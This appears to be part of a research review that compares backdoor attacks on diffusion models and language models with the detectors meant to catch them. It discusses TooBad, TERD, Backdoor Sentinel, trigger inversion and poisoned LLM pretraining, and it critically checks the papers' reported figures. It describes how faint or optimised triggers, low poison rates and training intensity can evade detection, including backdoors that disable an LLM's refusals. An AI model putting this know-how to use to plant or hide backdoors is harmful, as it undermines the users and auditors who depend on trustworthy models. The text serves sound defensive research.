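Han and colleagues' table for TERD is easy to read as the opposite of what it means. It lists a "TPR" of 100% and an "FPR" of 0% for UIBDiffusion, and 100% for both values for six older combinations of trigger and target. Normally, the first result would describe a perfect detector and the second a detector that flags everything.

The accompanying text defines "TPR" as the share of ordinary noise that TERD classified correctly and "FPR" as the share of triggered noise that it classified correctly. The "FPR" column seems to be what Mo and colleagues call the true negative rate. By these definitions, TERD caught all the triggered noise from the older attacks and none from UIBDiffusion, with no false alarms in either case.

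These results are for individual inputs, so they don't show whether TERD would have flagged the UIBDiffusion model as a whole. They cover one target, and the table doesn't compare poison rates. Han and colleagues copied the results for the older triggers from Mo and colleagues' paper.

Triggered noise may still be recognisable despite TERD's failure. A backdoored model that almost always produces the target with the trigger, and almost never without it, must distinguish the two kinds of noise, and a detector given the trigger could do so at least as well. High attack success therefore limits how well a trigger can be hidden in the noise. UIBDiffusion is protected because the defender doesn't know the trigger, and a better reconstruction method could remove that protection.

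### Detectors that do not reconstruct the trigger

Some newer detectors look for the effects of a trigger instead of trying to reconstruct it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, examine how a text-to-image model's noise estimates change during generation. The estimates usually change smoothly from one step to the next. A trigger pulls the image towards the attacker's target and can cause a sudden jump. For a prompt c, the method calculates the mean squared error between neighbouring estimates:

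TNCₜ(c) = MSE(ε̂ₜ(c), ε̂ₜ₋₁(c))

where TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. The auditor first calculates the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of this quantity for 500 clean prompts. The detector then flags a new prompt if its value exceeds μₜ + kₜσₜ at any of the monitored steps. The multiplier kₜ is lower early in generation, where the values vary most, and higher later, to limit false alarms.

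This method suits a different defender than Elijah does. The auditor never sees the model's parameters, but the company running the model has to provide the noise estimates. The auditor checks prompts as they arrive, so the method can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion, each with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. NaviT2I, the best of the older methods in the comparison, looks for unusual changes in neuron activity at the first generation step.

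| Attack | Target | Attack success | Accuracy, Backdoor Sentinel | Accuracy, NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch in the picture | 100% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| BadT2I, sentence | Patch in the picture | 100% | 91.2% | 74.5% |
| VillanDiffusion, text trigger | Whole picture | not given | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| EvilEdit | Dog becomes zebra | 46.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |
| DreamBooth | Dog becomes toy dog | 92.9% | 74.9% | 52.7% |

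Backdoor Sentinel averaged 86.1% accuracy. UFID, which checks whether images stay unusually similar when the input changes, averaged 64.5%. The two versions of T2IShield, which examines how the model connects words to parts of the picture, averaged 53.8% and 56.5%.

A more reliable backdoor wasn't consistently easier to detect. DreamBooth succeeded twice as often as EvilEdit, but Backdoor Sentinel had almost the same accuracy against both. The low accuracy against EvilEdit may partly reflect the attack's failures, because a trigger that doesn't work may leave nothing to detect. A detector that flagged exactly the 46.8% of triggered prompts on which EvilEdit worked, and no clean ones, would have an accuracy of 73.4%. This can't explain the low accuracy against DreamBooth, which nearly always worked. Wang and colleagues say that DreamBooth disturbs the noise estimates only slightly in the early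 steps. The five attacks differ in too many ways to show how success rate alone affects detection, and the tests don't vary the poison rate.

Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that penalised jumps between neighbouring noise estimates during training. As they increased the penalty, detection got worse, but image quality also fell, both with and without the trigger. This is some evidence that evading the detector lowers image quality.

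#### Faint triggers and false alarms

None of these five tests used a faint image trigger. One BadT2I attack used an invisible character, but that is a different case because the text encoder still receives the character as a distinct symbol.

Backdoor Sentinel might still work against a faint trigger, since it measures what happens during generation rather than the trigger itself. It did best when the target filled the whole picture, as it does in UIBDiffusion. But UIBDiffusion's trigger is in the starting noise, and Wang and colleagues tested Backdoor Sentinel only on triggers in prompts.

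They also give no false positive rate. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, an average accuracy of 86.1% means the false positive rate and the share of missed triggers add up to about 28%, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 28%. Even a 5% rate would interrupt one in 20 clean prompts.

The *BadRSSD* experiments tested DisDet, which compares starting noise with ordinary noise, at a 1% false positive rate. A fainter trigger should be harder for DisDet to detect because it changes the noise less. DADet instead looks for a loss of variety in the output of image-to-image models.

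Detection is also harder on some newer image generators. Backdoor Sentinel's average accuracy against four of the attacks was 83.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 78.5% on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues tested only the two BadT2I attacks on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. Backdoor Sentinel, which they adapted to that architecture, averaged 81.1% accuracy, while NaviT2I averaged 51.2%, little better than chance.

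## TooBad: the claim to improve all four criteria at once

Truong and Le present TooBad as an attack that improves success, poison rate, stealth and training time together. They observe that the choice of trigger matters a great deal, even when the rest of the attack stays the same. For example, a model might learn to respond to a pair of eyeglasses much faster and more reliably than to a stop sign. TooBad therefore searches for a trigger that is easy to learn.

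### A trigger that gives training a head start

Adding a trigger to the starting noise of a clean diffusion model usually produces a distorted image that looks nothing like the attacker's target. Some triggers move the image closer to the target than others do, and TooBad searches for one that moves it as close as possible. Fine-tuning then has to change the model less, so Truong and Le expect the backdoor to need fewer poisoned examples and less training. The search also keeps the trigger faint, so that noise containing it looks almost ordinary and detectors have trouble reconstructing the trigger.

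A perfect trigger of this kind would need no poisoning, because the clean model would already turn it into the target. It would be an adversarial input, meaning one that makes an unaltered model misbehave. TooBad's trigger is partway between an adversarial input and the arbitrary pictures that earlier attacks used.

The idea grew out of work on defence. Truong and Le had reported in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that an attacker could optimise a trigger to get near-perfect success with much less training. UIBDiffusion also optimises its trigger, but with an image classifier rather than a diffusion model as the guide.

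TooBad's fine-tuning follows VillanDiffusion, except that TooBad spreads the trigger over the whole image instead of pasting it into one part. The two attacks therefore differ in both the trigger and how it is added to the training images. UIBDiffusion also spreads its trigger over the whole image and did much worse in Truong and Le's tests, so spreading the trigger is probably not enough by itself. Comparing the optimised trigger with a random pattern of the same strength would show more directly how much the optimisation helps.

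### Success at low poison rates

The table shows the success rates that Truong and Le measured on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs, with a picture of a hat as the target. Each rate is an average of three runs.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 3% | 7% | 93% |
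| 5% | 2,500 | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 96% | 74% | 99% |

TooBad is far ahead at poison rates of 5% and below. At 10%, its lead over VillanDiffusion is small. VillanDiffusion's copies of the target have a higher SSIM at that rate (0.99 against 0.96), although Truong and Le write that TooBad wins on every measure there.

Even for TooBad, a very low poison rate makes the attack less reliable. With 100 poisoned images, about a third of the triggered outputs fail. The paper's headline figure of over 85% success at a 0.5% poison rate also depends on the target. At that rate, success was 83% with a cat as the target and 81% with a stop sign.

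#### Fewer poisoned exposures

BadDiffusion made good copies of its target after about 250,000 poisoned exposures on CIFAR-10, and was unreliable after 125,000. TooBad needed far fewer:

| Poisoned exposures | Poison rate | Epochs | TooBad's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 50 | 68% |
| 12,500 | 0.5% | 50 | just over 85% |
| 12,500 | 5% | 5 | nearly 100% |
| 25,000 | 1% | 50 | 93% |
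| 75,000 | 3% | 50 | 93% |
| 125,000 | 5% | 50 | 98% |

At 12,500 exposures, a short run with more poison did better than a long run with less. In BadDiffusion's results, by contrast, longer training could make up for a lower poison rate.

The faintness of TooBad's trigger may explain the difference. Truong and Le's limits on the trigger imply that its length on CIFAR-10 is at most about 3.7. In the idealised calculation for pure noise, the backdoor's answer gets about two-thirds of the weight for a typical input with a trigger of that length at a 0.2% poison rate, and 98% at a 5% rate. Longer training can't raise either figure. These weights are very close to the measured success rates, but that may be partly luck, because weights and success rates are different quantities and the calculation assumes an ideal network.

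The same calculation supports Truong and Le's account of why the attack works. Han and colleagues gave the length of earlier triggers as about 6, so an ideal model could recognise them at even lower poison rates than TooBad's. VillanDiffusion therefore probably failed at 3% poison because the network had not yet learned to use the trigger, not because the trigger was too faint. TooBad's trigger is fainter but seems to be much easier to learn.

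#### Other models

Attacking score-based models still took a lot of poison. TooBad's success rate on them was 69% at a 25% poison rate, 84% at 30% and 98% at 50%. The two older attacks had a 0% success rate at poison rates up to 45%, and reached 65% and 70% at a poison rate of 50%. TooBad therefore needs roughly half as much poison as the older attacks on score-based models, compared with a tenth or less on standard models.

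One of the error figures for score-based models looks doubtful. As the poison rate increases from 25% to 30%, TooBad's success rate rises by 15 percentage points, while its average MSE falls almost tenfold, from 0.392 to 0.041. If the successful copies had small errors, the failures at 25% would have to be about five times as far from the target as those at 30%.

Truong and Le tested TooBad on a latent diffusion model, using face photographs from CelebA-HQ. At a 5% poison rate, TooBad succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion and 19% for UIBDiffusion.

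### How much time TooBad saves

At a 5% poison rate, TooBad reached a success rate of nearly 100% within three to five epochs. The two older attacks still failed completely after five epochs and needed at least 30 to 50 epochs at a 10% poison rate to approach that success rate.

Truong and Le plot these results against epochs of fine-tuning and leave out the five-minute trigger search, which takes about as long as two epochs. Starting TooBad's curve two epochs later would make the plot fair, and TooBad would still be far ahead. TooBad takes 17 minutes in total, which is enough time for only about seven epochs of VillanDiffusion, since a 50-epoch run takes about 2 hours.

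A publisher with a graphics processor and a few hours to spare gains little from saving an hour and three quarters. The saving would matter more on a large model, but the search would also take longer there, because it has to run the model repeatedly to see where each candidate trigger leads.

Stopping after five epochs could also leave the quality of normal images poor, as stopping after 10 did with BadDiffusion. TooBad makes smaller changes to the model, so it may avoid this problem, but only FIDs measured after three to five epochs would confirm that.

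### The conflicting figures for the older attacks

Some of the success rates that Truong and Le measured for the older attacks are very different from those that Han and colleagues reported when they introduced UIBDiffusion:

| Attack and model | Poison rate | Han and colleagues | Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion, standard model | 5% | ASR 100%, SSIM 0.98 | ASR 16%, SSIM 0.17 |
| UIBDiffusion, standard model | 10% | ASR 100%, SSIM 0.99 | ASR 74%, SSIM 0.75 |
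| VillanDiffusion, standard model | 5% | ASR 56%, SSIM 0.69 | ASR 38%, SSIM 0.54 |
| UIBDiffusion, score-based model | 50% | ASR 12% | ASR 65% |
| UIBDiffusion, score-based model | 70% | ASR 29% | ASR 69% |

Training time doesn't explain the gap on standard models. Chou and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in the original VillanDiffusion experiments, but both later papers used 50, with the same learning rate and batch size.

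A different rule for success can't explain the UIBDiffusion results either. A stricter threshold could turn 100% into 16% if the copies were all slightly imperfect, but it wouldn't affect the SSIM, which has no threshold. An SSIM of 0.98 means that nearly all the outputs were good copies of the target, and 0.17 means that most were not, so the two groups' models evidently behaved differently.

The disagreement over VillanDiffusion may be due to chance alone. Han and colleagues' 56% matches nine successes in 16 images, and the 43.75% they report for a weaker trigger is exactly seven in 16. If they counted only 16 images, the 95% confidence interval for VillanDiffusion runs from about 30% to 80%, which includes Truong and Le's 38%. Results also vary a lot between runs near the point where an attack starts to work, as they did for BadDiffusion.

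For UIBDiffusion, the most likely cause is the trigger. Truong and Le generated their own from the published description, and small differences could matter. Han and colleagues found that a stronger trigger worked with less training, and that replacing their improved adversarial pattern with an ordinary one cut the success rate by more than half. In the idealised calculation at 5% poison, doubling the trigger's length from 1.8 to 3.6 raises the weight of the backdoor's answer from 21% to 97%. Confusing the brightness scale would change the trigger's strength by exactly a factor of two. This is a guess, and running both triggers in the same code would test it.

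A trigger that was too weak would not explain the results on score-based models, where UIBDiffusion did much better in Truong and Le's tests than in its original paper. VillanDiffusion also did better in one of their tests than in its original paper, so the errors, whatever they are, don't all favour TooBad. Chou and colleagues reported success with the stop sign and the hat on a latent diffusion model at a 70% poison rate, while Truong and Le got a 76% success rate at 10%.

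If Han and colleagues' figures are right, TooBad has no advantage over UIBDiffusion in success rate at 5% poison. The two attacks are close even at 2%, where the stronger version of UIBDiffusion's trigger also reached 100%, although some of its copies were poor. TooBad's lead would be limited to training time and to poison rates below 2%. No independent replication of TooBad or published reply to it had appeared by early October 2026, so all the evidence below 2% comes from Truong and Le.

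### What the detectors' zeros show

Truong and Le tested TooBad against Elijah, TERD and their own PureDiffusion, and none of the three detected any of its backdoors. All three rely on reconstructing the trigger, so a backdoor that prevents this can evade them all. The result doesn't show whether TooBad would also evade detectors that look for unusual starting noise or for jumps during generation.

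The table also gives each detector an accuracy of 0%, which is hard to explain whether or not the test included clean models. Any clean models should be the same for every attack, so a detector shouldn't pass some of them in VillanDiffusion's column and none in TooBad's. Truong and Le may have entered a zero whenever the reconstruction failed.

Elijah's failure against TooBad is weak evidence. In this test, Elijah caught only 15% of VillanDiffusion's backdoors, which had a visible stop sign as the trigger, though An and colleagues had reported an accuracy of at least 92% against three attacks including VillanDiffusion. TERD caught 86% and PureDiffusion 100%, so their failures against TooBad are stronger evidence. A replication by a group that designed neither the attack nor the best of the detectors would be useful.

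TooBad is no stealthier than UIBDiffusion, which also scored zero against all three detectors. The distances between the real and reconstructed triggers were almost the same for both attacks. But if UIBDiffusion worked only 16% of the time in these models, some of its apparent stealth may be due to its weak backdoor.

#### Does a stronger backdoor leave more traces?

According to the "quadrilemma", more poison and longer training make a backdoor easier to detect. TooBad's detection results don't test this, because they compare triggers instead of poison rates or training times. When Truong and Le removed the limit on the trigger's strength, PureDiffusion detected every TooBad backdoor. This suggests that the faint trigger protected the attack from detection, but the results don't show that using less poison helped.

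Truong and Le write that stronger backdoors "often leave more detectable traces", but the 2023 survey they cite, by Zou, Kim and Kang, doesn't help support this claim because it covers diffusion models in language processing. They may have meant to cite their own survey of attacks and defences for diffusion models, which is also in the reference list. Either way, testing the claim requires an experiment that varies the poison rate while keeping the trigger fixed.

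The main results also come from different models. TooBad succeeded with 0.5% poison after 50 epochs and with 5% poison after five. The detection table doesn't list a poison rate. To show that one attack meets all four criteria, Truong and Le would have to train a single model briefly with little poison, then report its success rate, the quality of its normal images and its detection results together.

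### Does the target leak into normal images?

Truong and Le compared the three attacks on five pretrained models at poison rates from 0.2% to 5%. They report that TooBad always had the lowest FID on normal images and the lowest MSE on the target. The FID result favours TooBad but is odd, because the older attacks had installed almost no backdoor at most of these rates and would be expected to do little harm to normal images. The MSE comparison is less informative, because in their main results Truong and Le mark the older attacks' MSEs as invalid at every rate below 5%.

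A faint trigger forces a trade-off between attack success and stealth that optimisation cannot remove. As with UIBDiffusion, triggered noise overlaps with ordinary noise, so a model that responds to the trigger will also produce the target for some ordinary inputs. If the trigger's length is 3.7, any model that produces the target for 98% of triggered inputs must also produce it for at least 5% of ordinary ones. At that rate, a user who asks for 100 ordinary pictures will get about five copies of the target image, a hat, and will notice. The minimum falls to about 1% at a success rate of 93%, and to below 0.1% at 68%.

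This calculation is not from the paper, and it assumes that the tests added the trigger to the noise at the strength the paper describes. If the tests used a stronger trigger, there would be less leakage, but the trigger would be easier to detect. Truong and Le mention that a backdoored model may occasionally produce the target without the trigger, but they rely mainly on FID to measure normal output.

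### Who can put the trigger into the noise?

In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, which appeared in the same month as Truong and Le's paper, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) object to the whole family of attacks to which TooBad belongs. An attacker who publishes a model normally has no access to the noise that a user's computer draws when the model runs, and so cannot add the trigger to it, however faint or effective the trigger is. Aiken and colleagues therefore conclude that such attacks "have little practical value". Their examples include BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion.

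Truong and Le argue that TooBad is practical because a malicious publisher, an insider or a fine-tuning service could install it, and because it needs much less poison than earlier attacks. They claim this makes backdoors a realistic threat rather than a theoretical one where people share models. But a publisher or a fine-tuning service has little need for a low poison rate. A contributor of training data does need one, but can't impose the modified loss that TooBad requires.

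After installing the backdoor, the attacker still has to get the trigger into the noise. An insider at a company that runs an image generator might be able to do that, as might a publisher who also supplies the software that draws the noise, but someone with that much control could often just return the target image. The attack makes more sense if the attacker uses somebody else's service and that service accepts noise or images from its users. Chou and colleagues tested VillanDiffusion on one such task, repairing damaged pictures. They also suggest a benign use, in which the owner of a model adds the trigger to prove that a copy is theirs.

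Truong and Le describe an extension of TooBad to models that take additional input, such as text. A trigger in a prompt would largely avoid the objection, because people choose and copy prompts. However, Truong and Le's main results all use triggers in the noise.

#### A backdoor that needs no trigger from the attacker

Aiken and colleagues' own attack works without access to the user's noise. The victim downloads a model to generate extra training images for a classifier, such as one that recognises traffic signs. When the model generates images of one particular class, it sometimes adds a small mark, even from ordinary noise. The classifier then learns to falsely associate the mark with that class. The published tests used a conspicuous magenta square so that software could count it easily.

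The square appeared in 3% to 29% of the chosen class's images generated from ordinary noise, and almost never in images of other classes. FID changed little. The researchers then trained classifiers on the generated images. In one version of the attack, the square made the classifiers assign the wrong class 98.5% of the time on German traffic signs and 86.9% on North American ones, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was over 90%, but accuracy on clean images fell by about 12 points. A more selective version, meant to make the classifier mistake one class for another without affecting the rest, did not work as intended.

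This attack is more practical than TooBad because it gives up some stealth. Its target must appear in ordinary output, where a user may see it. Even at the lowest rate, a user who views 50 images of the affected class has about a 75% chance of encountering the mark, though a subtler mark than the magenta square might go unnoticed.

Elijah also had some success against TooBad. At its original setting, Elijah reconstructed a working trigger in all 15 attempts on the German signs and 12 of 15 on the North American ones, but in none on CIFAR-10. Aiken and colleagues reply that the defender doesn't know which class is affected, so must repeat the search for each class and inspect hundreds of images every time. That is a lot of work for a model with 40 classes, but a defender can do it.

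## Language-model detectors: whether a stronger backdoor is easier to find

Most of the evidence on detecting backdoors in diffusion models comes from comparing different triggers, so it can't show whether stronger training makes a backdoor easier to find. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this more directly by keeping the triggers the same, varying how intensively a language model trained on the poisoned data, and measuring how often three detectors caught the backdoor. Training either less or more intensively than the default often made the backdoor harder to detect.

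### Three training intensities

Training intensity is how strongly training fits a model to the poisoned data. Yan and colleagues treat the poison rate, the learning rate and the number of epochs as the main factors that set it, and compare three settings. The success rates below come from the first version of their paper (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024), in which they tested only RoBERTa-Base.

| Setting | Poison rate | Training | Attack success |
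|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | Gentle; stops once the backdoor works | 74–91% |
| Moderate (default) | 3% | Ordinary; stops once the backdoor works | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | Harsh; continues long after the backdoor works | 100% in five of six cases, 75% in the other |

Accuracy on clean text was between 91% and 95% in every setting, so a user who checked only normal performance would notice nothing.

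All the models were classifiers that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, or forum posts into hateful and not hateful. The 2025 version added three models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which normally generates text but here chose between two labels. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

The settings differ in more than one respect, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the poison rate. Conservative training has a lower poison rate and a lower learning rate than moderate training. It continues until the backdoor works, so it isn't necessarily shorter. Aggressive training has the same poison rate as moderate training but a higher learning rate and more epochs.

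### How often the detectors caught the backdoor

Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, use trigger inversion. For each label that might be the target, they search for a piece of text t that minimises

L(t) = average of −log P(target label | x with t added)

where x is a clean text from another class. The detector then judges the model by how low the loss is and how often t produces the target label. The third detector, called Meta Classifier, doesn't look for a trigger. It learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by statistics of each layer's parameters, such as their average and spread. Its training examples were models made with default settings.

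The table gives the share of backdoored RoBERTa-Base models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers. Yan and colleagues report a similar trend for the other models.

| Dataset | Detector | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| Hate speech | Meta Classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
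| Film reviews | DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Meta Classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors give 18 combinations. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. Detection was best at moderate intensity in nine combinations. Detection improved steadily from conservative to aggressive training in only three, all with PICCOLO.

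These equal counts understate the evidence for aggressive training. In the moderate and conservative settings, every detection rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 models per combination. Five of the 12 reductions under conservative training are 10 percentage points or less, perhaps a difference of one or two models, compared with only one of the 12 under aggressive training.

Attack success predicts detectability poorly in these results. With the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, the backdoor succeeded 75% of the time in each of the conservative, moderate and aggressive settings. Yet DBS detected 30% of the conservative models, 25% of the moderate ones and none of the aggressive ones. Meta Classifier detected 95%, 45% and 33%, respectively.

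The detection rates cover only backdoored models, so they leave out false alarms. On 140 models from TrojAI, a standard detection benchmark, Yan and colleagues found that DBS caught 69% of backdoored models but also flagged 17% of clean ones. If it flags clean models as often in these experiments, its detection rates for the sentence-structure trigger on hate speech (15% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training) are no better than its false-alarm rate.

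### Why weak and strong backdoors both escape

According to Yan and colleagues, a conservatively trained model still gives a trigger search plenty of guidance, but the loss is high even when the search finds the real trigger. In their example, that loss was about 5.0 after conservative training and 0.6 after moderate training. A detector that requires a very low loss may therefore reject the real trigger.

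The direction of this effect is plausible, but a loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the reported success rates. When a two-label classifier chooses the target, it gives the target a probability above 50%, which means a loss below 0.7. The trigger in the example worked 74% of the time on film reviews, so the failures would need an average loss above 17 to bring the overall average to 5.0. That is equivalent to a probability of less than one in 20 million. The success rate on hate speech was higher, which makes the mismatch worse. The paper may have calculated this loss on a different scale.

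Stopping early can't be the whole explanation either, because moderate training also stops once success reaches the same 70% threshold. Moderate training probably overshoots the threshold by more, since the model learns faster from more poison. With the sentence trigger on film reviews, for example, moderate training ended at 90% success and conservative training at 74%.

Aggressive training also makes trigger inversion harder. The method searches for the trigger by repeatedly changing a guess in ways that slightly lower the loss. After long, aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar text, so for most guesses the loss doesn't indicate which changes would bring them closer to the trigger.

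This doesn't fit PICCOLO's results for the rare-word trigger. PICCOLO detected 100% of the aggressive models on hate speech and 93% on film reviews, compared with only 5% of the moderate models on film reviews. PICCOLO reconstructs whole words, while DBS works with the smaller pieces that language models split text into. This may help PICCOLO find a single word that the model has learned thoroughly, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

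Meta Classifier fails for another reason. Aggressive training moves a model's parameters much further from a clean model's than the other settings do, so the model doesn't resemble any example the detector was trained on. This larger shift is consistent with Truong and Le's claim that stronger backdoors leave more traces, but the detector's failure shows that larger traces don't always make detection easier.

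Yan and colleagues suggest training such detectors on models trained at different intensities. That could help, but the large shift may come from the aggressive training rather than from the backdoor. After aggressive training, Meta Classifier caught 0% of the hate-speech models and 33% of the film-review models, whichever trigger was used, so the trigger seems to have made little difference. A better detector would also need examples of clean models trained just as aggressively. Otherwise it might learn to flag any model that was fine-tuned for an unusually long time.

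### What remains of the trade-off

Attack success and detection usually rose together from conservative to moderate training, which mostly agrees with the "quadrilemma". From moderate to aggressive training, success rose in five of six cases while detection usually fell, which doesn't fit it. Against DBS and Meta Classifier, longer training generally made the attack stealthier as well as more reliable.

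Conservative training takes longer, but a publisher can easily spare the time. Yan and colleagues point out that the attacker trains the model only once, and that a success rate above some threshold may be good enough. An attacker therefore has little reason to use the settings that researchers choose for efficiency. Standard benchmarks hardly cover conservative training. TrojAI's language models, for instance, have poison rates between 1% and 10%, so none is as lightly poisoned as the conservative models.

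### An image classifier with very little poison

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from even lower poison rates. Its attack on an image classifier uses a different faint trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The table compares three poison rates.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images per class | Attack success | IBD-PSC, AUROC | BARBIE, violations (limit 5) | MM-BD, p-value (flags below 0.05) |
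|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 0.27 | 2 | 0.075 |
| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 0.75 | 3 | 0.120 |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 0.65 | 4 | 0.129 |

According to the paper's abstract, success reaches 91.3% at poison rates as low as 0.16%, but the measured success at 0.16% was 72%.

IBD-PSC checks whether the model's predictions for an individual input stay the same when the defender scales the model's parameters. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. By this measure, IBD-PSC did better than guessing at the two higher poison rates but failed at 0.16%. Lin, Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes undetectable at the lowest rate.

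That conclusion is too strong. An AUROC of 0.27 means IBD-PSC usually scored clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.73, almost as good as its result at 0.39%. A defender wouldn't know to reverse them, but the triggered inputs evidently still differed from the clean ones.

IBD-PSC's warnings were almost useless even at the higher poison rates, where its AUROC was better than chance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of triggered inputs caught, was only 0.04 or 0.05 out of a maximum of 1 at every poison rate.

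The poison rate had no consistent effect across the other detectors. BARBIE and MM-BD examine the whole model, and neither flagged it as backdoored at any of the three rates. BARBIE came closest to flagging it at the highest rate and MM-BD at the lowest. STRIP and SCALE-UP had AUROCs below 0.5 throughout.

### Detectors for models that generate text

A defender can try every possible target of a backdoor in a classifier because there are few of them, but the target in a text generator could be almost any passage, or a change in tone. *ConfGuard*, a paper on detecting backdoors in text generators, argues that this range of outputs makes defences designed for classifiers ineffective. Yan and colleagues left out attacks that make a model answer harmful requests, partly because they lacked suitable detectors. Their explanation of why aggressive training hides a trigger might still apply to a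 generator if the defender knew the target, but their experiments can't confirm it.

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published an equivalent of their three-way comparison for text generators, but the models needed for one may already exist. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and one to six epochs of training. However, most of the models have a 10% poison rate, the subtler attacks were trained for longer, and the paper doesn't report detection separately by poison rate or training length.

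Their most successful detector adds each of about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words), as well as the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Including the trigger in the list makes the test easier than a real search, especially when the trigger has several words, because a search through single tokens would never try it.

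This detector ranks candidate triggers by attack success, so it should find a more reliable backdoor more easily. But the trigger also has to succeed more often than other text that produces the same behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time and ranked first, although the median success of the other candidates was 53%. In one Qwen3-4B model, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are text that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

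Hughes and colleagues try to separate triggers from jailbreaks by calculating

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with candidate c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

For attacks on refusal, σ₁ measures how much a small change in the input alters the influence of the model's parameters on refusal. A planted trigger seems to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁ and therefore ρ. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers, but the paper's description of the method gives the limit as 0.70. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing the results, the method may do worse on new models.

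They also tried to hide backdoors by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on clean prompts. This reduced average success at disabling refusals from about 39% to 9% and roughly doubled the computing power needed. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training had ruined. These figures suggest that hiding a backdoor can make it less successful and require more computing power, but they don't measure whether the models became harder to detect.

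Other detectors for text generators look for signs that might well grow stronger with more intense training. *ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the model's output as it appears. According to *BackFlush* (2026), ConfGuard relies on the assumption that poisoned models respond to triggers with excessive certainty. A backdoor might therefore be easier to catch after aggressive training than after gentle training, which might produce too little certainty to detect.

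Another method samples text from the model without a prompt, to see whether it repeats poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it would not have worked as a trigger. More exposure to poisoned examples would probably increase memorisation, but one model isn't enough to measure by how much.

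Detection may depend less on how strong the backdoor eventually becomes if the defender can monitor training. *PoTS* (2025), which proposes checking the training steps, reports that a language model's final layers are highly sensitive to poisoned batches even at minimal poison rates. The attack needed much more poison to work well. In Llama-3.2-1B, a backdoor that made the model refuse requests succeeded 56.4% of the time when 10% of each batch was poisoned and 88.1% at 25%. If the final layers are that sensitive, an auditor could notice the poisoning before the backdoor became reliable.

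## Poisoned pretraining of large language models: a number of documents or a percentage

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. Developers then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone can publish a web page, so the contributor of training data, the weakest of the three attackers, can try to poison the pretraining data but can't be sure that the poison will end up in the dataset.

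Researchers first measured how much data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of the data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. One of these, a denial-of-service backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears in its input, persisted even at a 0.001% poison rate. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage was always the same amount of poison, and their experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

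### The same poison in datasets of different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

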